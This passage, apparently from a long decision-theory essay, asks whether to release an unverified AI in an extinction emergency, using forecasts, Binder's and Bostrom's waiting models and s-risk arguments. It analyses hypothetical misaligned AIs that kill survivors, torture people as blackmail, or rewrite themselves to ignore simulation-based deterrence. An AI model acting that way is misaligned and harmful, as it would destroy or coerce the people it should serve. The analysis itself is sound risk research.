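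According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov thought five missiles were far too few for an American first strike, which he expected to be large enough to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Ground radar was more reliable and showed nothing, though it could not have detected missiles until some minutes after launch. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) says he checked for a computer malfunction instead of passing the warning on, and 23 minutes went by before he knew he had been right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds over North Dakota for missile launches. RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, says he told an interviewer in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false.

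Petrov's main argument was that a real attack would be unlikely to begin with only five missiles. If one real attack in a hundred would begin that way, while half of all false alarms would show so few missiles, then seeing five divides the odds of a real attack by 50. The argument depends on knowing what a real attack would look like. It would have failed in 1979, when the screens showed a simulation of exactly the attack that officers expected, and they could tell it was false only by checking separate sensors. The problem is worse with grey goo, because no one has seen a real outbreak and observers could compare their instrument readings only with theoretical predictions.

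These officers, like someone deciding whether to release an AI, had minutes to judge a threat that seemed to leave no time for checking, and they were considering an irreversible act. But they had less to lose by waiting. An officer who wrongly doubted a real attack would have weakened his country's retaliation, though retaliation would not have saved the people under the missiles. Someone who wrongly doubts the goo may lose humanity's only chance of survival. The false-alarm rates are therefore a better guide to the dilemma than the officers' decision to wait.

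### The German bomb

The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb had inferred the danger rather than received an alarm. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can be split. Germany also had a strong chemical industry, access to uranium and some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Fear that Hitler would get the weapon first drew many refugee scientists into what became the Manhattan Project.

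Those facts were all true, but the conclusion was wrong. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The Allies did not know this, so they sent an intelligence mission called Alsos behind the advancing armies, with the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific head. In November 1944 he read papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was still at an early stage. In April 1945 the mission reached the village of Haigerloch and found an experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. Germany surrendered in May, two months before the first American test.

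The Manhattan Project closely resembles the dilemma in one respect. People hurried to build something extremely dangerous because they believed that somebody else was about to do worse, and they could not see the other side's laboratories. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of nanotechnological war likewise rested on weapons that he expected others to build. The news that Germany had abandoned its bomb changed little. Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944 after hearing it, but nearly all his colleagues carried on.

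The mistake does not show that starting the project was a bad bet. If there was a 10% chance that Hitler would get the bomb first, and perhaps impose a permanent tyranny on Europe or beyond, it was defensible to build one in case he did. The government could still decide later not to use it. Releasing an AI with a 1% chance of turning out well requires a d above 99%, and the decision cannot be reconsidered afterwards. Evidence good enough to justify the Manhattan Project would therefore be far too weak to justify release.

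### What forecasters expect

Any alarm requires some estimate of the danger, and forecasters have tried to provide one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 169 participants from June to October 2022. Roughly half were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

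*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in a forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. The disagreement about AI was even wider. A commenter under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that, excluding seven people, the tournament's estimates of extinction through AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

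Later research has not shown whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people on opposite sides of the dispute worked on it together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 short-range questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well and both beat the educated public. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters especially. This gives some reason to distrust the lowest estimates of danger from AI, but forecasters who were wrong about AI test scores could still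 be right about the risk of extinction.

Estimates of the risk can depend more on how the question is asked than on who answers it. Williams and the institute describe a survey of college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, that researchers ran alongside the tournament. The median estimate of the risk was 5% in one version of the survey and one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, in another. One version asked for percentages and the other for odds, and they showed different example probabilities. Either difference could have caused the drop.

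This matters for the decision to release because people with no training in small probabilities may put humanity's chance of surviving without the AI at 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, depending on the response format they are given. Anyone asking for an estimate of d in an emergency should ask for it in both formats and worry if the answers differ.

Forecasts like these can serve as prior probabilities in Bayes' rule. The table spreads each risk evenly over the weeks until 2100 and applies the detector described at the start of this section. The last row uses the median estimate from 59 attendees of a February 2026 summit on preventing existential catastrophes. Their estimate also covers permanent disempowerment of humanity.

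| Starting estimate | Chance in one week | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million a week | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 99.0% |
| Superforecasters, 1% by 2100 | 1 in 400,000 | 2% | 99.6% |
| Experts, 6% by 2100 | 1 in 66,000 | 13% | 99.9% |
| Summit attendees, 25% by 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 42% | 99.99% |

These figures make the alarm look more reliable than it is, because they count every cause of extinction and a detector of nanomachines covers only one. Even so, no group in the table could justify release after a single alarm if the AI had a 1% or 10% chance of success. After two independent alarms, every group would be at least 99% sure that something terrible had begun. A second good instrument would therefore bring the tournament's two sides into agreement, which four months of argument failed to do. Whether that instrument is independent of the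 first matters far more than which side's starting estimate is right.

### Forecasts and warnings of 2026

The institute's newer surveys cover somewhat different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) concerns artificial general intelligence and contains no forecast of extinction. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and their median date, if it happens, was 2050.

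The next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from 19 May to 10 June. Experts forecast the chance of a catastrophe, defined as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their median forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
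| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the experts estimate a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion people alive, so the chance of extinction must be lower. The highest forecast for 2030 is only 1%, or about 0.2% a year.

Public warnings can sound far more urgent. In 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said we had "maybe a year" to act. That is a deadline for action, and the AI catastrophe he wants to prevent could come much later. A doctor may likewise give a patient a month to start treating a disease that would take years to kill. Hinton could be right about the deadline even if the chance of extinction within the year were small.

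Other short-range forecasts concern lesser harms. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought it 62% likely by the end of 2050 and, if it happens at all, gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together, these estimates imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts which of 24 risks could do the most severe harm within five years. The leading answers included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, as well as false information and the concentration of power. None of these experts claimed anything close to a 99% chance of extinction within five or seventy-five years, though a reader may mistake a headline about severe AI risks within five years for such a forecast.

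### Why no record of extinction exists

A defender of release can object that history could never contain a warning of extinction that came true, because no one would have survived to record it. People looking back would find only false alarms, however reliable the warnings were.

Survivorship removes true alarms from the record, so the fact that all earlier alarms were false does not show that the next one must be. But a weak alarm is still weak evidence, because survivors can measure the rate of false alarms, which is needed for Bayes' rule. Officers held four threat assessments in 78 weeks, and they could count those whatever happened afterwards. Survivors cannot learn from the record how often the alarm would sound in a real catastrophe, but that rate cannot exceed 100%, so the alarm cannot be much stronger evidence than it is at the 99% assumed above. Most nuclear wars would also leave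 somebody alive to remember the warning, so the record of missile alarms is less distorted than a record of true extinctions would be.

The objection is more serious for the starting estimate. People on a very dangerous world would also find, whenever they looked, that they had survived, so humanity's survival so far may not show that extinction is rare. Even so, suppose there are 1,000 safe worlds, each with a 0.1% chance of extinction per century, and 1,000 dangerous ones, each with a 50% chance. After ten centuries, about 990 safe worlds and one dangerous world still have inhabitants. A survivor who does not know which kind of world they live on therefore has good reason to think it is safe.

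Philosophers dispute whether people can treat their own survival as evidence that the risk of extinction is low, since they could not have observed any other outcome. The dispute hardly matters for this dilemma, because people have not yet lived with self-copying machines. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, it shows only that the dangers people have lived with for some 300,000 years, such as earthquakes, diseases and falling rocks, are small.

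### Catastrophes that could be known in advance

Near-certainty about an unprecedented disaster is possible, for example when the threat is an asteroid. An asteroid's path follows from laws of gravity that astronomers have tested for centuries, and each new observation narrows the range of possible orbits. Observatories in different countries can measure it independently. In October 2008 astronomers found a boulder a few metres across about 19 hours before it reached the Earth, and correctly predicted that it would enter the atmosphere over northern Sudan. The same method would have worked for an asteroid ten kilometres wide, and nobody would have needed a record of past extinctions to trust the prediction.

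Astronomers can also correct false alarms by making more observations. In February 2025 the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, and further observations then cut it almost to zero. Early estimates often rise before they fall, because as measurements narrow the range of possible paths, the Earth can take up a larger share of that range until a better measurement excludes it. Releasing an unverified AI when the estimate was 3% would have been unnecessary, as a few more weeks of observations showed.

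Asteroid impacts are the most predictable catastrophe, but they are seldom urgent. Asteroids large enough to threaten humanity are bright, and astronomers can usually track them for decades before any impact, which leaves ample time to work on verifying an AI. A large comet from the outer solar system would be a harder case, because telescopes might find it only a year or so before impact. Its orbit could then justify near-certainty that it would strike soon, but would be much weaker evidence that nobody could survive underground or deflect the comet with a nuclear explosive.

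## Whether a failed release could be worse than the catastrophe

A misaligned AI could hunt down people who had survived a comet impact by sheltering underground, and releasing it would then kill more people than the comet alone. The calculations so far have set F, the value of a failed release, at 0, on the assumption that the AI and the catastrophe would be equally deadly. F is negative if a failed release is worse than the catastrophe and positive if it is better.

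### How small a loss reverses the verdict

In Nesov's example, which sets a 1% chance of success against a 99.9% chance of doom, refusal is worth 0.001 and release is worth 0.01 if F is 0. If F is −0.01, release is worth

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−0.01) = 0.0001

which is a tenth of the value of refusal. A loss equal to one hundredth of the value of humanity's survival has reversed the verdict, because the release fails 99 times out of 100 and humanity almost always pays the extra cost. Setting the two options equal in the release inequality gives the lowest F at which release is still worthwhile:

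F = ((1 − d)W − sV) / (1 − s)

The table sets d to 99.9% and V and W to 1. The middle two chances of success are estimates from "How likely an unverified AI is to avert the catastrophe".

| Chance of success (s) | Lowest F at which release is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.998 |
| 12% | −0.135 |
| 3.6% | −0.036 |
| 1% | −0.009 |

Releasing an AI with a 50% chance of success can be worthwhile even if failure would be worse than the catastrophe by almost as much as survival would be better. If the chance is 1%, release is worthwhile only if failure would be hardly any worse than the catastrophe.

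F is the average value of all the ways a release can fail. Suppose 99% of failures kill everyone and are worth 0, while the other 1% produce something as bad as survival is good. F is then −0.01, and refusal is the better bet. If the worse outcome were a hundred times as bad, refusal would be the better bet even if only about 1 in 11,000 failures produced it.

### What the catastrophe would leave behind

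F depends on the catastrophe as well as on the AI, because the scale sets the catastrophe at 0 whatever it leaves behind. Suppose an engineered disease is about to kill every human but no other animal. Another species might become intelligent over tens of millions of years and build a civilisation as valuable as ours. Let r be the chance of this, and suppose a misaligned AI would kill all humans and make such a civilisation impossible. If we instead set a permanently dead Earth at 0, release is worth 0.01 and refusal is worth 0.001 + 0.999r. Refusal is better if r is more than about 0.9%.

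Nobody knows how often intelligence evolves. Animals existed for more than 500 million years before one species built cities, which suggests that it is rare, but the Earth may stay habitable for complex life for another billion years. An r of 0.9% does not seem too high after a disease that spares the apes, or after an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which mammals survived. Grey goo would consume every living thing and its machines would remain, so r would be close to zero. The usual version of the dilemma, which uses grey goo, is therefore one of the most favourable to release.

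Some existential catastrophes leave people alive. Suppose the threat is a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, and life under it is worth 30% as much as life in freedom. A hostile AI would take that 30% away, so release makes sense only if its chance of success is above about 30%. A physical disaster might also leave survivors. If they could rebuild, the disaster was not an existential catastrophe, and that possibility belongs in d. If they would live on with no hope of recovery, their remaining lives belong in F.

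Even when everyone dies either way, the timing can matter. Suppose a comet will strike in a year, and we count only people now alive, who could otherwise expect to live 40 more years. An AI that kills them today takes a year of life from each of them, which makes F about −0.026, too low to justify releasing a 1% AI. Release becomes worthwhile only in the last four months or so before impact, provided the AI can still stop the comet in the time left. With grey goo, the lost time is a few days, which lowers F by only about 0.0002 and doesn't affect the decision.

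### Life elsewhere in the universe

Misaligned AI could also do harm beyond the Earth. In the 2008 discussion of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one commenter listed asteroids among the dangers that might deserve money before AI does. Another objected that an asteroid would not stop interesting life from arising elsewhere. He was comparing it with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned system that acts without malice but puts all matter to a worthless use. Such an AI might spread at close to the speed of light and convert everything it could reach into paperclips.

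A sceptic replied that if this were likely, an alien AI would already have converted us. The universe has been calm enough for life for about 8 billion years, and the galaxy is 100,000 light years across. Even at 1% of the speed of light, an AI could cross it in 10 million years. The response was that aliens may be extremely rare. But if they are, an AI from Earth would find few of them to harm. The greatest loss would come if simple life is common and civilisations are rare, since the AI would then reach many worlds before intelligence could evolve there. The fact that no AI has converted Earth is also weaker evidence than the sceptic supposed, because nobody would be left on a converted planet to notice.

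Another reply was that an AI with so odd a goal would probably lose to any alien civilisation it met. That would protect only civilisations advanced enough to fight it, and younger ones would still be exposed.

Even a small risk of this kind can change the verdict. If one alien civilisation as valuable as ours would otherwise arise within the AI's reach, and a failed release has a 1% chance of preventing it, F is −0.01 and Nesov's 1% AI should stay switched off. With ten such civilisations, a 0.1% chance is enough. Those civilisations might destroy themselves or build misaligned AIs of their own, and either possibility reduces the loss. Humanity might also displace other life if it survived, which would lower V and W.

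### Suffering on a vast scale

A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is a risk of far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Such an outcome could make F much lower than −1 even if there were no other life in the universe to displace. A participant in the 2008 discussion who compared AI with asteroids explicitly left out "hell-worlds with negative utility". Another recommended Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer kills all but five people and tortures the survivors.

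An AI with the motives of Ellison's computer is improbable. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, which tries to give a misaligned AI reasons to spare humanity, argues that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would gain almost nothing from torturing people. It might keep some of them to trade with aliens, and torture would ruin the trade. Torture would be useful only as blackmail against a benevolent AI, and only if such an AI was reasonably likely to exist.

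Indifference is a more plausible cause of mass suffering than malice. An AI may build large numbers of lesser minds to do its work. Pain is widespread among vertebrates, probably because it steers behaviour efficiently, and the AI might use it to control those minds for the same reason. Humans also evolved empathy, but they did so among creatures that needed one another's help, and an AI without equals would have no such need. Turchin expects advanced AIs, whatever their final goals, to run many simulations of entire human worlds to learn what other AIs they might meet. If the simulated people are conscious, their wars and diseases would cause real suffering. The amount of suffering would depend on which kinds of mind can suffer. If suffering requires an elaborate model of oneself, few of the AI's workers may be capable of it, but if simple programs can suffer, there could be trillions of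 victims.

A failed release could also be worse than the catastrophe if it is a near miss, in which the AI's goals are almost right. An AI might preserve the human species without caring about anything else that people value, and keep billions of people alive in conditions they would do anything to escape. One reply is that the easiest way to preserve people is to keep them unconscious in sealed containers, because miserable people try to kill themselves. That outcome would be about as bad as extinction. But an AI whose goal required people to be awake could not keep them unconscious, so small differences in the wording of the goal could determine whether people suffer.

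Turchin accepts that badly specified benevolence could result in an s-risk. But he thinks anyone who came so close would have solved most of the problem, so a truly benevolent AI would soon appear and either trade with the flawed one or fight it. This offers little reassurance in the grey-goo case, because there is only one AI and it would control the Earth before anybody could build another.

Partial safety work can make release a worse choice if it makes a near miss more likely. Suppose hurried work raises the chance of success from 1% to 3.6%, but also creates a 3% chance of a near miss worth −1. Release is then worth 0.036 − 0.03 = 0.006, less than the 0.01 it was worth without the work. If the near miss is worth −2, release is worth −0.024 and refusal is better. An AI that knows something about human values has more ways to go wrong than one that knows nothing about them, which would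 probably kill everyone. Turchin similarly worries about giving an AI a fixed description of benevolence as its goal, because the description will probably contain mistakes. He would rather the AI treated people well as a means to some unrelated goal, because it could then work out for itself what treating them well involves.

People also disagree about how much suffering should count. Somebody who gives it ten times the weight of equal happiness would value a hell as large as the good future at −10, and a one in 1,100 chance of that hell would be enough to forbid release in Nesov's example. The same person should also value human survival less, because it brings suffering and might spread it to other planets. If V and W fall to 0.1, F can be no lower than −0.0009. On the most pessimistic of these views, survival has no positive value, so nothing justifies the release.

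### Why a misaligned AI might leave people alive

A failed release could also turn out better than the catastrophe. The AI has its own reasons to stop the goo, which would consume its computers too, and it might not bother to kill anyone afterwards. In the 2008 discussion, timtyler thought that our successors might preserve humans out of historical interest. Turchin estimates that benevolence would take less than 0.1% of an AI's resources. This estimate seems high, because the Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. He adds that killing humanity is irreversible, and that an AI still learning about the world may regret it. If the AI needs the Earth's matter at once, it could store human minds and rebuild the planet later.

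Suppose a failed release has a 10% chance of leaving people alive but permanently without control of their future, and such a life is worth half as much as a free one. Then F is 0.05, a release with a 1% chance of success is worth nearly 0.06, and d has to exceed only 94% instead of 99%.

An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips will not give up even the one two-billionth of the Sun's light that reaches Earth unless it gets something in return. It also has a reason to kill people, since humans, having built one AI, could build a rival.

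In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested a way to reward a misaligned AI for sparing humanity. Humanity could resolve now that if it ever builds an aligned AI, that AI will simulate misaligned ones deciding what to do with their creators, and will reward only those that spare them. A real misaligned AI could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations. If it puts the chance that it is at one in a thousand, and the reward is worth a millionth of everything it could hope to gain in the real world, the expected reward is a billionth of that total. That is more than it would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight, if it has many stars to use.

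*Things that could go wrong* (2007), a post on Nelson's blog, calls the scheme only a possible "last line of defense". The first weakness it lists is that an AI might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation. This is a serious problem in an emergency, because an AI fighting the goo would have to act within hours. Others have pointed out that an AI could alter itself to ignore all such offers and threats before it looked at the outside world. An AI might also test whether it was in a simulation by using so much computing power that nobody could keep simulating it.

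The AI has to believe that somebody might have built an aligned AI to run the simulations. The dilemma also makes this harder to believe, because the people releasing the AI think humanity is 99.9% certain to die otherwise.

### Trade with an AI that might have existed

Around 2010, a participant in online discussions of Nelson's idea drew a stronger conclusion from it. They argued that a misaligned AI, though far worse than an aligned one, is much better than extinction. Anyone who could replace extinction with a misaligned AI, while barely reducing the chance of an aligned one, should therefore do so.

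The reasoning rests on a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, a being who reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Before the toss, people disposed to pay can expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while people disposed to refuse can expect nothing. Some decision theorists conclude that you should pay. Others say you should refuse, because the coin has already landed and paying now would only lose you $100.

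In the case of a release, the coin flip corresponds to whether the AI turns out aligned or misaligned. A misaligned AI gives a small part of its universe to human purposes, as the person in the puzzle hands over the $100, because an aligned AI would have given part of its own universe to paperclips if it predicted that the misaligned AI would give part of its universe to humans, and only then. The two AIs never meet, so each acts on what it can work out about the other's reasoning. Extinction leaves nobody to make such a deal with, so the argument concludes that a misaligned AI is better than extinction.

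The size of the deal depends on the odds. Suppose an aligned AI had a 1% chance of existing and would have given up 10% of its universe. This offer is worth 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of a universe to the misaligned AI, so it will give up at most about 0.1% of its own. If people value resources in proportion to the amount, they gain nothing overall, because the 10% they would lose in one case out of a hundred cancels the 0.1% they gain in each of the other 99. They gain only if a small fraction of the resources gives them a much larger fraction of the value. That is plausible, since a thousandth of a galaxy would be more than enough to keep everyone alive. If such a small fraction provided half the value of the whole, a 2% chance that such deals work would make F 0.01.

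Another participant applied the argument directly to the dilemma and thought that launching even a misaligned AI would be very reasonable if nanobots were swarming over the Earth. Asked later whether the argument still held, the original author gave the same ranking as a best guess but was significantly less sure of it. The author pointed to comparable cases where the answer came out differently, thought the original argument was not much more rigorous than those comparisons, and found it hard to see how anyone could use it.

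AIs that can trade in this way could also use the same means to threaten each other. A misaligned AI might torture people to extract resources from an aligned AI that would have cared about them, which is the blackmail Turchin mentions. The theory would then make F negative. Nobody has a good estimate of which effect would be larger, so the argument does little to justify a release unless a rough estimate of F is enough. For a 1% AI, F has to be known to within a hundredth.

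### Whether a misaligned AI has value of its own

We have so far treated a universe of paperclips as worthless. But a misaligned AI might instead create things that are good in themselves, even if no human would have chosen them. Yudkowsky took this for granted in his 1999 definition of failure, under which an AI that killed everyone but survived was not a complete loss.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises picturing every misaligned AI as a paperclip-maker. Based on a Twitter poll, the author believes this picture is a major reason many effective altruists expect such AIs to produce little of value. The post makes the same criticism of the argument that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious. The poll doesn't show what a misaligned AI would actually be like. Present systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so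 their goals may be less alien than random ones, though a system can imitate what people write without sharing their goals.

The post quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had considered the question in more detail. Christiano separates two easily confused questions, whether an AI has experiences that matter morally and whether we should be glad if it gets what it wants. An AI that suffers deserves kindness, but its suffering is no reason to give it the galaxy. He thinks people who compare AIs to children could as reasonably compare them to companies, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit.

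Christiano calls a misaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. On the scale used here, that requires an F of at least 0.9. He argues that some misaligned AIs would meet this standard. If a simulated planet produced a civilisation much like ours, its members might deserve the universe about as much as we do, and a decent species might rather hand control to them than run a serious risk of extinction. A laboratory facing the goo is unlikely to have such a civilisation ready, but a failed release only needs an F above 0 to be better than extinction.

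Christiano guessed, very tentatively, that misaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. He wrote that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%. If F were 0.25, a release with a 1% chance of success would be the better bet at any d above about 74%, and one with no chance of success would be the better bet above 75%. Nobody should rely on the number that heavily. It concerns what AIs would do with other stars and galaxies, and leaves out what happens to the people on Earth. Christiano strongly prefers an aligned AI, since it leaves humanity free to think longer before doing anything irreversible. The goo would remove that freedom too, so this reason is weaker in the emergency than it is today.

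The AI's own welfare can also lower the value of success. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both building dangerous ones and mistreating them. An AI that saves humanity because its makers trained it to serve might itself have been mistreated. V would then be less than 1, which counts against release. The mistreatment of one AI would matter little compared with the deaths of everyone who would otherwise die, but the mistreatment of millions of copies would matter more.

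### Catastrophes and moral views

The table gives the sign of F for a failed release that kills everyone quickly and then spreads through space. It leaves out suffering and trade, which could move any entry in either direction.

| Catastrophe | Only people now alive count | Other civilisations count too | The AI's achievements also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey goo, within days | About 0 | Negative if there is life within reach | Positive if they outweigh the life displaced |
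| Disease that kills only humans | About 0 | Negative | Uncertain |
| Comet, a year away | Slightly negative | Negative | Uncertain |
| Permanent tyranny | Strongly negative | Strongly negative | Uncertain |
| A rival's misaligned AI | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

On an impersonal view that counts future humans but no other species, F is again about 0 for the goo, since both outcomes end human history. The last row describes the danger that Shane Legg had in mind in 2008. If a careless rival is about to release a misaligned AI, whatever a failed release would do to other worlds or other minds will probably happen anyway. The premise that failure makes things no worse is strongest in this case, as long as the two AIs would fail in similar ways. If the rival's AI would kill everyone and the more careful project's might end in a near miss, F is negative.

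Someone unsure which moral view is right might average over them, although philosophers dispute whether values from different theories can be compared. For example, this person might give a 10% chance to a view on which F is 0.25 because the AI's achievements count, a 10% chance to a view on which F is −0.5 because the AI would displace other life, and an 80% chance to views on which F is 0. The average is −0.025, so an AI with a 1% chance of success should stay off. If this person instead gave the first view a 20% chance and the second 5%, the average would be 0.025 and the same AI should be released. If the catastrophe is 99.9% likely, an AI with a 12% chance of success would be worth releasing on either set of figures.

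## Whether there is really no other action

Comparing immediate release with permanent refusal leaves out a third choice, which is to keep testing the AI and release it later. An AI with a 12% chance of success today may have a better chance next month. People can wait in almost any emergency, if only for an hour, so it is rarely literally true that no other action exists.

### When to stop waiting

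Bostrom cites Binder's minimal 2021 model of this choice. The *background hazard*, h, is the yearly rate of catastrophe from causes other than the AI while people wait. The AI's risk, p, is the probability that releasing it now would destroy humanity, so p = 1 − s. Safety work reduces p at a rate of k a year. A successful release ends the background hazard for good, a failed one kills everyone, and the only aim is human survival.

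If people release the AI after t years, humanity survives with probability

e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

where the first factor is the chance that no catastrophe strikes during the wait, and p is the AI's risk at the end of it. Waiting a little longer lowers the AI's risk at the rate kp. It also exposes people to the hazard, but this costs them something only if the AI would have worked, so the loss is h(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as kp is larger than h(1 − p). The two are equal, and survival is most likely, when

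p = h / (h + k)

The table applies this rule with k at 10% a year.

| Background hazard | Risk at which to release |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1% |
| 1% a year | 9% |
| 3 a year (catastrophe expected within four months) | 97% |
| 120 a year (catastrophe expected within three days) | 99.9% |

If the hazard rate is 0.1% per year, people with an AI that is 50% likely to kill everyone should work on it for another 39 years before releasing it. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then about 95%, compared with 50% if they release it today. If the hazard rate is 3 per year, they should release the same AI immediately.

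The second row could describe a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war. If it cares mainly about its own survival, it will accept nine times the AI risk that humanity as a whole should accept. If a new safety technique cut p from 15% to 8%, the government would release the AI immediately, although everyone else would be better off if it waited.

Even a hazard of 3 a year does not always call for immediate release. An AI with a 1% chance of success has a p of 99%, which is above the limit. The best time to release it is about 12 weeks later, when its chance of success has risen to 3.2%. There is about a 50% chance that the catastrophe comes first, but waiting still raises humanity's overall chance from 1% to 1.6%.

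This result assumes that p shrinks by a constant proportion, which makes a nearly hopeless system improve very fast. Nesov would reject that assumption, because he thought partial progress on safety was almost worthless. More generally, people should wait as long as the AI's chance of success is growing proportionally faster than h. If a year's work would only double the chance from 1% to 2%, the chance is growing far too slowly to match a hazard of 3 a year, and people should release the AI now.

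If safety work has stopped altogether, k is 0 and the formula allows any risk short of certain death, because a constant hazard would eventually kill everyone anyway. But people may be able to reduce the hazard by other means. If they can bring the total future risk without the AI down to 20%, an AI with a 50% risk should stay off even if nobody can improve it.

### A catastrophe with a known date

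Binder's model assumes that the catastrophe is equally likely to strike on any day. If astronomers know that a comet will arrive in exactly a year, the hazard is zero until then, and waiting adds no danger as long as the AI still has time to act. If the AI needs two months, its builders should test it for the first ten, whatever its risk. Two catastrophes that are both four months away on average can therefore require opposite decisions. People may have to release a 50% AI now if the catastrophe could strike at any moment, but should keep testing if its date is fixed.

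The builders will probably not know how long the AI needs to avert the catastrophe. Suppose it is equally likely to need any length of time between one and five months. Its chance of finishing in time is 100% if they release it five months before the catastrophe, 75% with four months left, 50% with three and 25% with two. If each month of testing multiplies the chance that the AI is aligned and able by 1.1, they should release it with five months left. If each month multiplies that chance by 1.5, they do best to wait until three or four months remain.

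Waiting may also show that the alarm was false. Suppose the comet is 95% likely to hit and the AI has a 10% chance of working. Releasing the AI now gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving, and never releasing it gives 5%. If a measurement next month will show whether the comet will hit, and the AI can still act afterwards, waiting for the result gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%.

Grey goo falls between these cases. Once people have measured its growth, they may know roughly when it will reach them, but a countermeasure that would work today may not work after ten more doublings. The deadline for releasing the AI is the last moment at which it could still stop the goo, which could be days before the last human would die.

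### Bostrom's waiting times

The 97% limit in Bostrom's 2026 paper applies to a choice between now and never. To work out how long people should wait, he keeps the same yearly death rates, m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, and adds safety work that cuts the AI's risk by a fixed percentage each year. His formula implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

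(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

This is nearly Binder's rule, except that the danger of waiting is ordinary death instead of extinction. Subtracting m₁ accounts for the life people enjoy while they wait. The table lists some of the waits Bostrom calculated and the risk at launch that the formula gives for each.

| Yearly fall in the AI's risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% | Launch when the risk reaches |
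|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 58.1 years | 93% |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the AI soon becomes safe and there is little reason to wait longer. When it is slow, a year of waiting makes the AI hardly any safer, and one person in 40 loses their chance at a much longer life in that time. The longest waits are justified when progress is between these extremes, or when the AI is almost certain to kill everyone.

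When other existential risks are low and safety is improving by 10% a year, Bostrom's rule allows a launch at a 19% risk, whereas Binder's allows only 1%. The rules differ because Bostrom counts deaths from old age that an earlier launch might have prevented, while Binder counts only extinction. If catastrophe is expected within four months, both rules allow a risk of about 97%, because ordinary mortality adds almost nothing to so large a hazard.

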